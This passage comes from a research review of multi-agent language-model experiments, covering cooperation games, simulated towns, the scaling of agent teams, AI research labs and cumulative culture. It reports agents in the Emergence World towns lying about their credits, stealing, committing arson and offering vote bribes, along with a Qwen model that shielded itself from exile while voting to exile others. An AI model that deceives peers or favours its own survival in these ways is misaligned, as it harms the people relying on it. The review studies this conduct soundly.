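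Vallinder and Hughes tested reputation by having language models play a version of the donor game. Each group had 12 agents, all using the same model and starting with 10 units apiece. Donors decided how much to give, and recipients got twice that amount. No two agents met more than once. A donor could see what the recipient had last given, what the partner who received that gift had given before, and so on for up to three rounds.

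After 12 rounds, the richer half of the group survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own and joined the next generation. Vallinder and Hughes ran ten generations five times with each of three models.

Recipients gained twice what donors gave up, and after the first round donors always had some record to judge by, so the game easily satisfied the reputation rule. Of the three models, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made much use of this, and its groups became much more cooperative in three of their five runs. GPT-4o's groups became slightly poorer over the generations in all five runs, while some of Gemini 1.5 Flash's groups made promising gains and then collapsed.

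Claude's results may have depended on how the first generation behaved. In the three successful runs, first-generation agents gave away 50% to 54% of their units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group may need a minimum level of initial generosity, but five runs are too few to establish one.

In a second version, donors could punish recipients by spending units to destroy twice as many of theirs. This option made Claude's groups richer, even though they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. It made Gemini's groups, which punished in about 14%, much poorer.

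It is less certain that reputation caused Claude's success. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they read, so giving might have risen even if generosity brought no advantage. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem in a different experiment by including a comparison group without selection.

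The GovSim test lets agents that share a natural resource talk to each other. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a fishing version, in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If the lake starts full, all five agents can therefore take 10 tons each per month indefinitely. A group succeeds if the resource lasts 12 months.

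Groups of GPT-4o agents succeeded in 53% of runs across the three kinds of resource, groups of Claude 3 Opus agents succeeded in 47%, and groups of most other models never succeeded. Many of these failures came more from poor foresight than from greed. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch on their own, no model chose a sustainable one more than about 30% of the time. Telling the agents what would happen if everyone took more than a sustainable share made the resource last four months longer on average.

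Discussion also helped. Without it, the better models overused the resource by about 22%. Cooperation was less likely to last when a newcomer was instructed to pursue only its own profit. GPT-4o's success rate then fell from 53% to 33%, although in one run the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

### Newer models in mixed groups

Newer models reason better, but this does not make them more cooperative by default. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play four games against one another in every combination. Each model had instructions to maximise its own points. In one-off games, the newer models nearly always defected, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games.

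Tewolde and colleagues then added mechanisms that make cooperation worthwhile for selfish players. They measured the results on a scale where 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. Without any mechanism, the average was 7%. With one, it was:

- 23% to 32% when agents met new partners and could see their records;
- 59% when they kept playing with the same partners;
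- 70% when they could hand their decisions to a mediator whose rules everyone knew;
- 80% when they could agree to binding payments that depended on what each of them did.

In theory, full cooperation was possible with all of these mechanisms. The prisoner's dilemma in the test had payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which give a threshold of (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5 for the chance of another round. The test used a chance of 0.8. Changing it to 0.7 or 0.9 made little difference when agents kept the same partners, which fits the theory because all three values are above the threshold. But when partners changed, agents cooperated more when the chance of another round was lower, which the theory does not predict.

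The poor result for reputation is surprising because software can keep good records. Agents cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. They also did worse when they could see how their partners' earlier partners had behaved, although the more stable norms depend on that information.

*Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) suggests one possible reason. Without further guidance, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro approved of almost all cooperation and disapproved of almost all defection, whatever the reputations of those involved. Agents that judged this way would think worse of a donor who refused to help a cheat. That study did not use the same models as CoopEval, so the connection is only a guess.

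Binding payments worked best, but the test's software enforced them automatically. Agents with different owners would need a trusted payment system or a court to enforce payments. The agents did write the terms themselves, and one good proposal was often enough because every agent could vote for it.

Tewolde and colleagues also calculated what would happen if users kept switching to whichever models earned the most. With binding payments, a mediator or repeated play, cooperation rose to between 90% and 100%. Without any of these mechanisms, cooperation fell further. Such mechanisms might therefore determine whether competition between AI companies favours cooperative or selfish agents.

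Penalties are harder to judge because somebody has to agree to impose them. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) changed GovSim so that agents could write laws as short programs and vote on them, and the software would enforce them. A law could limit catches, fine agents, redistribute fish or exile a member. Each agent needed seven units of fish a round to survive. Rehm ran each main condition five times with each of eight models.

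When fish were plentiful, 75% of groups with laws lasted 12 rounds with nobody starving, compared with 52.5% of groups without laws. This difference was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for multiple comparisons. When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, only 2.5% of groups with laws succeeded, and no groups without laws did.

In that situation, a group could save itself by exiling a member early, but across the main runs, agents passed only 1.6% of the exile laws whose preview named the agent that would go. In a separate test of one such law, support rose from 8% of votes when the preview named a victim at once to 55% when the removal would happen later. Some agents were also more willing to remove others than themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own bills 85% of the time when they would remove another agent, and 3% of the time when they would remove Qwen itself.

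Starting the group with a shared reserve of 100 units raised the success rate in the worst conditions to 27.5%. All five agents survived in 10 of the 11 successful runs. Cooperation was much easier when the group could help its weakest members instead of deciding which to remove.

### Fifteen days in five simulated towns

The company Emergence AI ran a much longer and less controlled test, which its researchers Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe in *Emergence World*. Ten agents lived in each of five simulated towns for up to 15 days. They had more than 120 tools, lasting memories and access to live news. Their energy ran down constantly, and they died if it reached zero. They needed credits to restore it, and they could earn these through their neighbours' votes, receive them as gifts or steal them.

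The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception. Agents could change the rules or remove a resident if 70% of voters agreed. Every town had the same ten roles, such as scientist, conflict mediator and resource strategist. Four towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mixture of the four. The crime figures below come from Emergence AI's blog post *EMERGENCE WORLD* and cover punches, thefts and arson.

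| Town | Survivors out of 10 | Crimes | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Moderate activity, with some real disagreement |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | A few proposals before the town collapsed |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | No votes |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | The most votes and the most disagreement |

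A town's survival is a poor measure of cooperation. All the Gemini agents survived despite hundreds of crimes. GPT-5-mini's agents died because they failed to do what they needed to stay alive, which suggests a lack of competence more than conflict. In the peaceful Claude town, Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases of agents deceiving others about their credits, more than in any other town. Typically, an agent asked its neighbours for a credit and claimed to have none left, although the town's records showed it still had some.

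The towns also show that unenforced promises are unreliable. Grok's agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two deals across all five towns. No bribe succeeded, because the promised payment never arrived, the other agent voted differently or somebody returned the money.

The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. Crimes made up 0.4% of the Grok agents' actions there, compared with 4.6% in their own town. Gemini's rate fell from 5.3% to 4.2%, while Claude's rose from zero to 0.04%. Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's behaviour depends partly on its neighbours.

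Emergence AI emphasises the change in Claude and suggests that a safe agent can learn bad habits from others. The evidence for this is thin. Claude agents in the paper committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by one agent whose assigned role was to take risks that others avoided. The improvement in Grok was far larger, but it too comes from a single run.

Two of the three Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes reported in the company's paper on the mixed town. (The company's blog post gives a total of 352.) The third committed only three, so differences in role or chance must have mattered as well as the model. Flora's instructions, for example, suggested using resources to "build loyalty or destabilize rivals". Crime in the mixed town levelled off, but according to the blog post this happened when seven of the ten agents died, so it is weak evidence that the survivors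 had developed better norms.

The shared instructions also encouraged some conflict by telling agents that punching and intimidating others could raise their influence, while warning that violence was a crime. Every town had the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the differences between models, but they do make the crime totals a poor predictor of how agents would behave elsewhere.

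Emergence AI designed the towns, ran them and scored the results. It says it ran each version several times with broadly similar outcomes, but it reports detailed figures for only one run per town. It also used cheaper models rather than each company's best. Akkil and colleagues therefore make no statistical claim about which model is best. The study tested only one mixture of models, so it cannot show whether mixed groups in general cooperate more or less.

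### The evidence for each condition

None of these experiments used agents with separate owners who could lose real money, so the results are more useful for comparing the experimental conditions than for predicting how often commercial agents would cooperate.

| Condition | What theory requires | Evidence from AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated contact | A chance of meeting again of at least 0.5 for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, with no known last meeting | Fairly good. Tewolde and colleagues found 59% of the possible gain in mixed groups, compared with 7% in single games. |
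| Reputation | A chance of knowing a partner's record greater than cost divided by benefit | Weak. It achieved only 23% to 32% in the same test, and in Vallinder and Hughes' donor game only Claude's groups clearly improved, in three runs of five. |
| Verifiable commitment | A promise that others can check or that somebody will enforce | Strong when software enforces the deal, with 70% to 80% of the possible gain. Unenforced offers mostly failed in the towns that Akkil and colleagues studied. Nobody can yet verify a language model's intentions by reading its weights. |
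| Sanctions | Penalties that outweigh the gain from cheating, and agents willing to impose them | Mixed. Punishment helped Claude's groups in the donor game and harmed Gemini's. Rehm's agents rarely voted to exile a named member. |
| Shared norms | Agreement on what counts as cheating and when a refusal is justified | Limited. Discussion reduced overuse in the test by Piatti and colleagues, but a selfish newcomer often undid the agreement. Grok's better behaviour in the mixed town comes from one run. |

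## Whether a group of agents discovers more than one agent

Even agents that cooperate perfectly can repeat one another's work or spend most of their time on messages. They also use computing power that could instead let a single agent think for longer. A group therefore adds to discovery only if it finds things that one agent with the same resources would miss or take much longer to find.

### The arithmetic of parallel work

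Suppose a project would take one agent 100 hours. Several agents could split 90 of those hours, but the other 10 are steps that must happen in order. Ten agents would finish in 10 + 90/10 = 19 hours, which is 5.3 times as fast as one agent. A hundred agents would finish in 10.9 hours, or 9.2 times as fast. The additional 90 agents save only about eight hours, and no number of agents could finish in less than 10 hours.

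The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about computer processors in 1967. If n agents can share a fraction p of the work equally, the time they need, as a fraction of one agent's time, is

(1 − p) + p/n

Real groups are slower than this. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training agents with collective rewards, extends the formula to

(1 − p) + p/(nφρ) + d

Here φ is the fraction of time agents spend on the task instead of on messages, ρ is the fraction of their parallel work that is useful, and d is the time the group loses while agents wait for one another.

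The value of φ depends on who talks to whom. Suppose an agent spends 1% of its time on each colleague it communicates with. If all 100 agents communicate with one another, each spends 99% of its time on messages, and the group is no faster than one agent. Such a group is fastest with about 50 agents, when it is 7.4 times as fast as one agent. If the agents instead report to one another in a tree, like the staff of a company, the average agent spends only about 2% of its time on messages, and a group of 100 keeps nearly all of its speed. But wasting half of its parallel work would cut its speed to 8.4 times that of one agent, and also losing five hours to waiting would cut it to 5.9 times.

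One agent can also be overloaded even if the agents spend an average of only 2% of their time on messages. If the other 99 all reported to one orchestrator, it would spend 99% of its time on messages. A large group therefore needs layers of managers, and each manager loses some detail when summarising the work below.

Much of the waste comes from agents having to learn the same things separately. *SquidAgent* (2026) calls this re-exploration cost. If three agents each write part of a program, each must first learn the conventions of the existing code, which a single agent would learn only once. Someone then has to fix any mismatches between the three parts. *SquidAgent* splits a task only if it estimates that the slowest agent's time, plus the time spent on relearning and fixing mismatches, will be less than one agent would need for the whole task.

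Messages also use computing power, and *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts each one twice because one agent writes it and another reads it. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds that agents coordinate in ordinary language, which is less precise than the signals between processors. In its example of a code review, the best group has about five agents, or half as many if each agent costs four times as much. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent in groups of about eight. This measures only efficiency, so a larger group might still produce a better application.

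Scientific research has an additional problem, because a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. Two factories can make twice as many cars as one, but two teams that write the same paper add only one paper to science. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, also points out that many experiments consist of steps that must wait for earlier ones. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over. He expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, but thinks there will still be a limit to how many can work usefully at once, and that this limit has barely been studied.

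Errors can also build up as agents pass work along. If ten agents work in sequence with nobody checking the results, and each has a 95% chance of adding no mistake, the final answer has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of being free of mistakes.

### More agents or more computing power

The best-known result in favour of groups comes from Anthropic's 2025 research system. A group of Claude Sonnet 4 agents led by Claude Opus 4 scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The group divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

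The group probably had far more computing power as well. In Anthropic's data, a group typically uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent, since a group uses about 15 times as many as a chat and a single agent about four times as many. Anthropic says its groups work mainly because they "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance.

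So the 90% gain shows that the whole system was better, but not how much the division of labour contributed. The result is still useful because it shows that a group can turn extra computing power into better answers, whereas one agent with a full context window may have no good way to use four times as many tokens. Working in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%, a speedup that customers might pay for.

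A company that cares about cost would judge the result differently. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord similarly criticizes graphs of the longest tasks AI agents can complete for leaving out how much the agents cost to run.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared one agent with five kinds of group on questions that require several linked facts, such as where the director of a certain film went to school. They tried to give both sides the same budget by limiting the number of tokens each could use for thinking, and they repeated the test with models from three families.

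With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 39.0% of the questions correctly on average, and the best kind of group, two agents debating, answered 38.0%. The single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except 100 tokens. Debate led at that budget by 37.0% to 29.0%, but 100 tokens were too few for either system to reason usefully.

Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can see, and M a message that an agent writes from C. If I(Y; C) is the amount of information that C contains about the answer, then

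I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

because a message cannot tell its reader more about the answer than the material it came from. An ideal agent that sees everything will therefore do at least as well as one that sees only messages about it.

Real agents fall short of this ideal because they use long texts badly. Tran and Kiela expect groups to catch up when a single agent's context is so long or cluttered that the agent overlooks important information. The theorem also assumes that the single agent starts with all the information. If ten agents each read a different library, and no single context window could hold all ten, their messages may contain facts that one agent would never have seen. The result is therefore a good reason to doubt that groups do better than one agent when they only discuss a question, but it is much weaker evidence against groups that search or experiment.

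### Which tasks benefit

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of single agents and groups so far. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked as a single agent and in four kinds of small group, with the same tools and instructions. In the first kind, agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers together. The second used an orchestrator, the third used debate among equals, and the fourth combined the two.

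The table compares two of these groups with a single agent. The changes are relative, so a rise from 35% to 63% counts as +81%.

| Task | Single agent's success | Separate agents | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
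| Command-line computer tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Debate gave the best results on web searches, at +9%, and on office work, at +6%. Across all the tasks and kinds of group, the average effect was −0.3%.

Financial analysis divides naturally among agents because one can study a company's official filings while another follows news about regulation and a third looks at its operations. The Minecraft tasks don't divide naturally this way. A single agent can make a stone wall by looking up the recipe, putting six blocks in place and crafting it. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary. The token budget was fixed, so messages between the agents left fewer tokens for thinking.

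Most scientific projects contain both kinds of work. Reading 500 papers on a disease resembles the financial task, while a long derivation or a series of experiments resembles the Minecraft one. The results suggest using a group for the reading and leaving the derivation to one agent.

Kim and colleagues also measured how groups went wrong. Cemri and colleagues had earlier identified 14 types of failure in groups of agents, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). These fall under three headings:

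- **Specification:** the task or the roles are unclear, as when Anthropic's orchestrator gave its agents only a topic.
- **Misalignment between agents:** they misunderstand one another or work from different assumptions. For example, one agent might report sales in thousands and another read the figure as single units.
- **Verification:** nobody checks the result properly, so the group might hand over a program that it never ran.

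An orchestrator helped most with forgotten information. Agents left out something they needed in about 16–25% of cases at baseline and 8% with an orchestrator. Contradictions fell from 12–19% to 9%. But groups also made mistakes that a single agent cannot, such as misreading a message or assigning the same job twice. These occurred in 1.8% of cases with an orchestrator, 3.2% with debate and 12.4% in the hybrid groups, which had the most complicated rules.

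In the study, separate agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for agents under an orchestrator. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the record of each run. The groups' failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. The separate agents' setup was also unusually poor, since nothing compared their answers or chose the best one.

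It is also unclear whether the groups and single agents had equal token budgets. Kim and colleagues say they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per attempt on average, but they also say that groups need 1.6 to 6.2 times a single agent's token budget for the same performance. If the groups did use more tokens, their failures at planning look even worse, and some of their gain in financial analysis may have come from the extra tokens.

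Larger groups needed many more rounds of work. A single agent took about seven turns per task and a group with an orchestrator about 28. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to such figures, on which n agents take

2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

turns. For ten agents this gives about 157, or 22 times as many as for one. The curve extends beyond most of the data, but a smaller test with up to nine agents also found a limit. Groups using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and debating groups using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached their best size sooner.

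### Whether stronger models still need groups

Kim and colleagues found that groups helped most when a single agent was weak. In their statistical model, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit disappears when P is about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 45%. Above that level, a group still pays for all its messages but has fewer failures left to correct. In 15 of 16 further comparisons, this rule correctly predicted whether the best kind of group would beat a single agent.

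If the rule is right, any given task will eventually stop needing a group as models improve. This would matter less for discovery than for office work, because researchers can always move on to problems that a single agent usually fails to solve.

But the evidence for the exact threshold is weak. Each of the 16 comparisons used only 20 tasks. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that the effect behind the threshold lost its statistical significance once Kim and colleagues accounted for correlation between results on the same benchmark. Part of the pattern can also come from how the group's advantage is calculated. If a single agent gets lucky, its score rises and the group's measured advantage over it falls, even if the group had no real effect.

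Yang and Shi tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They published their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations with six models. In each group, an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent used the company's database and a third advised on policy. The three shared one limit on output tokens, which Yang and Shi based on the number the single agent used.

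The groups scored 28 percentage points lower on average than a single agent. They did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and company that passed the study's basic checks, and tied in the other. In the two cases where the rule predicted that a group would do better, the groups scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the token limit, the groups at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

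This careful test of one arrangement had a serious flaw. The orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of its orders for changes exactly as written. Yang and Shi had planned to fix such a problem and repeat the test, but they did not run the full repeat. They also used small or inexpensive models, such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. A conversation with one customer is also hard to divide among agents, so the result is weak evidence about research with the strongest models of 2026.

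### Many small teams

The best recent evidence for groups comes from tasks that software can score. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 12 such tasks, including writing machine-checked proofs, speeding up code for graphics chips and finding ways to break into a web browser. Each agent worked for 12 hours and could have its attempts scored along the way. Most of the tests used Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model.

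Wang and colleagues compared 100 agents working alone, in ten teams of ten, and in one team of 100. Team members shared a forum where they could post and read notes at any time, and they had no manager or assigned roles. In every case, only the best result counted.

Ten teams of ten beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and their scores were 27% higher on average. The largest gain was on Carleson Formalization, which involves writing machine-checked proofs. The best team scored 54.8 out of 100 on it, and the best lone agent scored 19.0. The researchers also tried a single team of 100 on four tasks. The ten teams beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%, and on two of them the big team did worse than the best of 100 lone agents.

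A simple model explains why the middle arrangement tends to win. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N attempts scores, on average,

μ + σa_N

where a_N is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for 100. On a task called Graph Node Classification, lone agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 ≈ 81.7. Teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should score 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 ≈ 92.1. The model predicts a 13% advantage for the teams, and the measured advantage was 17%.

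A single team of 100 gets only one attempt, so it cannot benefit from picking the best of several. To make up for this, it would have to score much better on average than a team of ten, but on all four tasks the average score fell when the team grew from 64 agents to 100. The model correctly predicted whether teams would win on 9 of the 12 tasks, though it is less reliable when scores don't follow a bell curve.

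The comparison also shows that communication helped. On the same classification task, an average team of ten scored 79.0, while the best of ten lone agents scored 69.1. Both groups had ten agents working for the same amount of time, so the difference must come from what the team members shared. Teams had a similar advantage on eight of the 12 tasks.

Giving one agent more time helped less than adding a second agent. On that task, an agent's average score was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after 12. Two agents sharing notes for six hours each used the same total time and raised the average by 5.4 points. This is compatible with Tran and Kiela's result, because their agents answered short questions from facts they already had, while Wang and colleagues' agents could try things, see the score and tell others what had worked.

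The Qwen teams even competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model. Ten Qwen agents cost about as much as one or two GPT-5.6-sol agents. When the budget for each side was the price of five GPT-5.6-sol agents, the Qwen teams did better on four of eight tasks. GPT-5.6-sol scored well but gave similar results each time, so running it again added little. Wang and colleagues repeated the main comparison with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which is also stronger than Qwen. Teams helped little on tasks that were easy for the model and clearly helped on hard ones. This fits the general idea behind Kim and colleagues' rule, whatever the exact threshold.

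Teams did worse when one agent managed the others and assigned the work. The manager may have stopped agents from following up promising ideas of their own. In Kim and colleagues' study, an orchestrator was useful for catching mistakes, but here the scoring software already did that.

The success of separate small teams also fits Derex and Boyd's experiment with partly connected groups of people, and is further evidence against Patel's plan for a central mind.

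The method depends on a reliable scorer, which most questions about nature lack. Choosing the highest of many scores also favours any attempt that exploits a fault in the scoring. The results don't show what would happen with thousands of agents. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups the same well-defined research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents mostly duplicate work. Wang and colleagues have run a similar test with groups of up to 100.

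### Teams of different models

Copies of one model may all overlook the same thing, so one might expect mixed teams to do better. Singer and Garzino Demo give the discovery of DNA's structure as an example of complementary skills. Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data revealed constraints on the structure, and James Watson and Francis Crick, who had different theoretical tools, used those constraints to work out the double helix. Trammell similarly suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

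The first tests with AI are less encouraging. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on the web search task. With an orchestrator, they scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. With debate, they scored two points higher, mostly because of the stronger member. The workers' abilities seemed to matter more than the orchestrator's. Among Anthropic's models, a weak orchestrator with strong workers scored 42%, while a team of strong models scored 32%.

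These teams mixed strong models with weak ones, so they are a poor test of diversity. Franklin brought different skills from Crick's, not weaker ones. A better test would combine models of similar ability that make different mistakes, on a problem that no single approach is likely to solve.

### AI research teams

A few groups of agents have worked on real scientific questions, with results people could check in a laboratory. Swanson, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe one such group in *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies*. The aim was to find nanobodies (small antibody fragments) that bind to newer variants of the virus that causes Covid-19.

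The human researchers set the goal and the agendas. An agent acting as principal investigator then chose a team of an immunologist, a computational biologist and a machine-learning specialist, while another agent served as critic. In a series of meetings, the agents decided to modify four known nanobodies and combined existing programs into a sequence that suggested and ranked changes, producing 92 designs. People made and tested the nanobodies, and two of them bound better to recent variants while still binding well to the original virus.

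The tests are good evidence that the designs worked, but much weaker evidence that the group was necessary, because every member was the same language model with different instructions. A single agent might have chosen the same programs if someone had asked it to consider immunology, computation and criticism in turn. The programs that predict protein structures and binding also did much of the technical work.

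Google's AI co-scientist relies more on competition. As Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, a scientist states a research goal, some agents propose hypotheses, and others criticise, compare and improve them. The hypotheses compete in a tournament with ratings like those of chess players. In one project, the system suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Experts selected candidates from these, and some inhibited cancer cells in laboratory tests. Many drugs that work on cells in a dish later fail in patients, so this is an early result. Genewein and colleagues imagine a future in which almost anyone could run such a tournament for a few dollars.

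In another project, the co-scientist proposed an explanation for how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. It matched what a team of biologists had found in experiments but not yet published, so their results were an independent check on the idea. However, the biologists had also chosen the question and supplied background, which can greatly narrow the search.

The tournament resembles Wang and colleagues' method of making many attempts and keeping the best. But their agents had software to score each attempt, while the co-scientist's agents had to judge hypotheses before anyone tested them. The ratings rose as the system used more computing power, but they came from the system's own comparisons. If the agents share a mistaken view of what makes a drug promising, a longer tournament could make them more confident in the wrong candidate.

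OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was easier to check, but a correct proof does not show how many of the company's roughly 10,000 agents were needed to find it.

To measure what the group adds in biology, researchers could compare a team of agents with a single agent given the same model, tools, background and number of tokens as the whole team. They could also run many single agents separately and keep the best proposals. Laboratory staff would then test candidates from all three sources without knowing where each came from. This would separate the value of the group from the value of the model and its tools, but it would cost much more than marking a computer benchmark because someone would have to make and test every extra candidate.

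## Whether AI populations build on their own earlier work

A group of agents can beat a single agent at one task and still start the next task with only what its model learned in training. Companies usually freeze a model's weights after training, so a population of agents can build on its earlier work only through files, code or messages that later agents read.

### What accumulation needs

Suppose a hundred agents are looking for a better battery material, and new agents replace them every day. To build on earlier results, the new agents need a lasting record of them, a way to tell good results from bad ones, and the ability to copy a recipe without mistakes. They also need variety, because exact copying alone improves nothing in Henrich's model of the collective brain.

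Storing text takes very little computing power, so a large archive is evidence only that the text was kept. If each note refers to the one before, agents are at least reading the archive, but the hundredth note may be no more useful than the first. The best test is to let one population read its archive, withhold the archive from another, and compare how well they do at the same task.

The doubts about Vallinder and Hughes' donor game showed that steady change over the generations does not prove improvement either. Agents can also work out a better strategy by reasoning, without inheriting anything from earlier generations. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* prevents this by not telling agents the market's rules.

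### What agents could do in 2024

In *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024), Nisioti, Risi and colleagues used the video game Little Alchemy 2, in which players combine items to make new ones, such as fire and water to make steam. Players start with four of the 720 items. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) counts 259,560 possible combinations, of which 3,452 work, or about one in 75.

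A single GPT-3.5 agent with 200 attempts did no better than a program that combined items at random. Nisioti and colleagues then formed groups of six agents and showed each agent which combinations its neighbours had tried and whether they had worked. In some groups, all six agents were neighbours. In others, the agents worked in pairs and sometimes visited another pair for 50 turns.

The agents copied badly even though they could see this record. As the game went on, each agent had a growing list of items that a neighbour had made but it had not. Agents in the fully connected groups were slower to copy, perhaps because they had more to read.

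The partly connected groups found more items, as Derex and Boyd's human groups had, but only when the researchers' software added each new item directly to the neighbours' inventories. When agents had to copy items themselves, Nisioti and colleagues saw no difference between the two arrangements. They also did not check whether GPT-3.5 had memorised solutions to the game. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because it shows how poorly agents running an early model used what their neighbours had learned.

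*Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026) returns to the same game, with simulated players that approximate human choices and with sharing rules that can change as the game develops. *GlossoGen* (2026) reports more encouraging results on copying by language models. Its agents invented new languages and passed some of them on to newcomers, including agents that could not have built those languages alone. The paper concludes that current models have the foundations for cumulative culture. Inheriting a language that an agent could not have invented is an important part of that, but later generations would also have to improve the language.

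*Project Sid* tested much larger groups in the video game Minecraft. In villages of 30, agents with identical personalities became farmers, miners, guards and so on within 20 minutes, and mostly kept those roles. They specialized only if they could infer what the others were trying to do. In another experiment, 25 agents paid tax and voted on the tax law. When one vote cut the rate from 20% to between 5% and 10%, the share of their goods they handed over fell from 20% to 9%.

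Altera also ran societies of more than 1,000 agents, but its game server could not keep up and agents sometimes stopped responding. Its results on culture come from a single run with 500 agents. Twenty of them were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion whose god is a spaghetti monster, and were told to convert the rest. The number of converts was still rising after two hours, but it could not have fallen, because once an agent mentioned the religion, Altera counted it as a convert from then on. Altera also counted any agent that mentioned pasta or spaghetti as an indirect convert.

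The 500-agent run shows that ideas can spread through a population of agents, but Altera did not measure whether the ideas got better. Altera also ran a test with 49 agents, repeating the conditions of an earlier test in which the agents started too far apart to interact. The 49 agents collected about 320 kinds of item between them, a third of all those in the game, and then found almost nothing new. Because this test measured what agents could do separately, the result does not show a limit on group progress. Altera acknowledges that agents trained on human writing cannot show how a society would invent democracy or money from nothing.

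### Laboratories that read their own papers

In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) came much closer to a proper test. They built an archive where automated laboratories could post papers and search for earlier ones. Each laboratory was a team of agents that read the literature, ran experiments and wrote up the results. The laboratories tried to find better ways of prompting a small model, GPT-4o mini, to solve the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500.

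One laboratory wrote 40 papers in a row, reading five papers from the archive and five by human researchers before each one. GPT-4o mini solved 70.2% of the problems without help and 78.2% with the best method the laboratory found. When Schmidgall and Moor repeated the procedure without giving the laboratory access to the archive, the best results levelled off at 73.4% and 73.8% after about ten papers.

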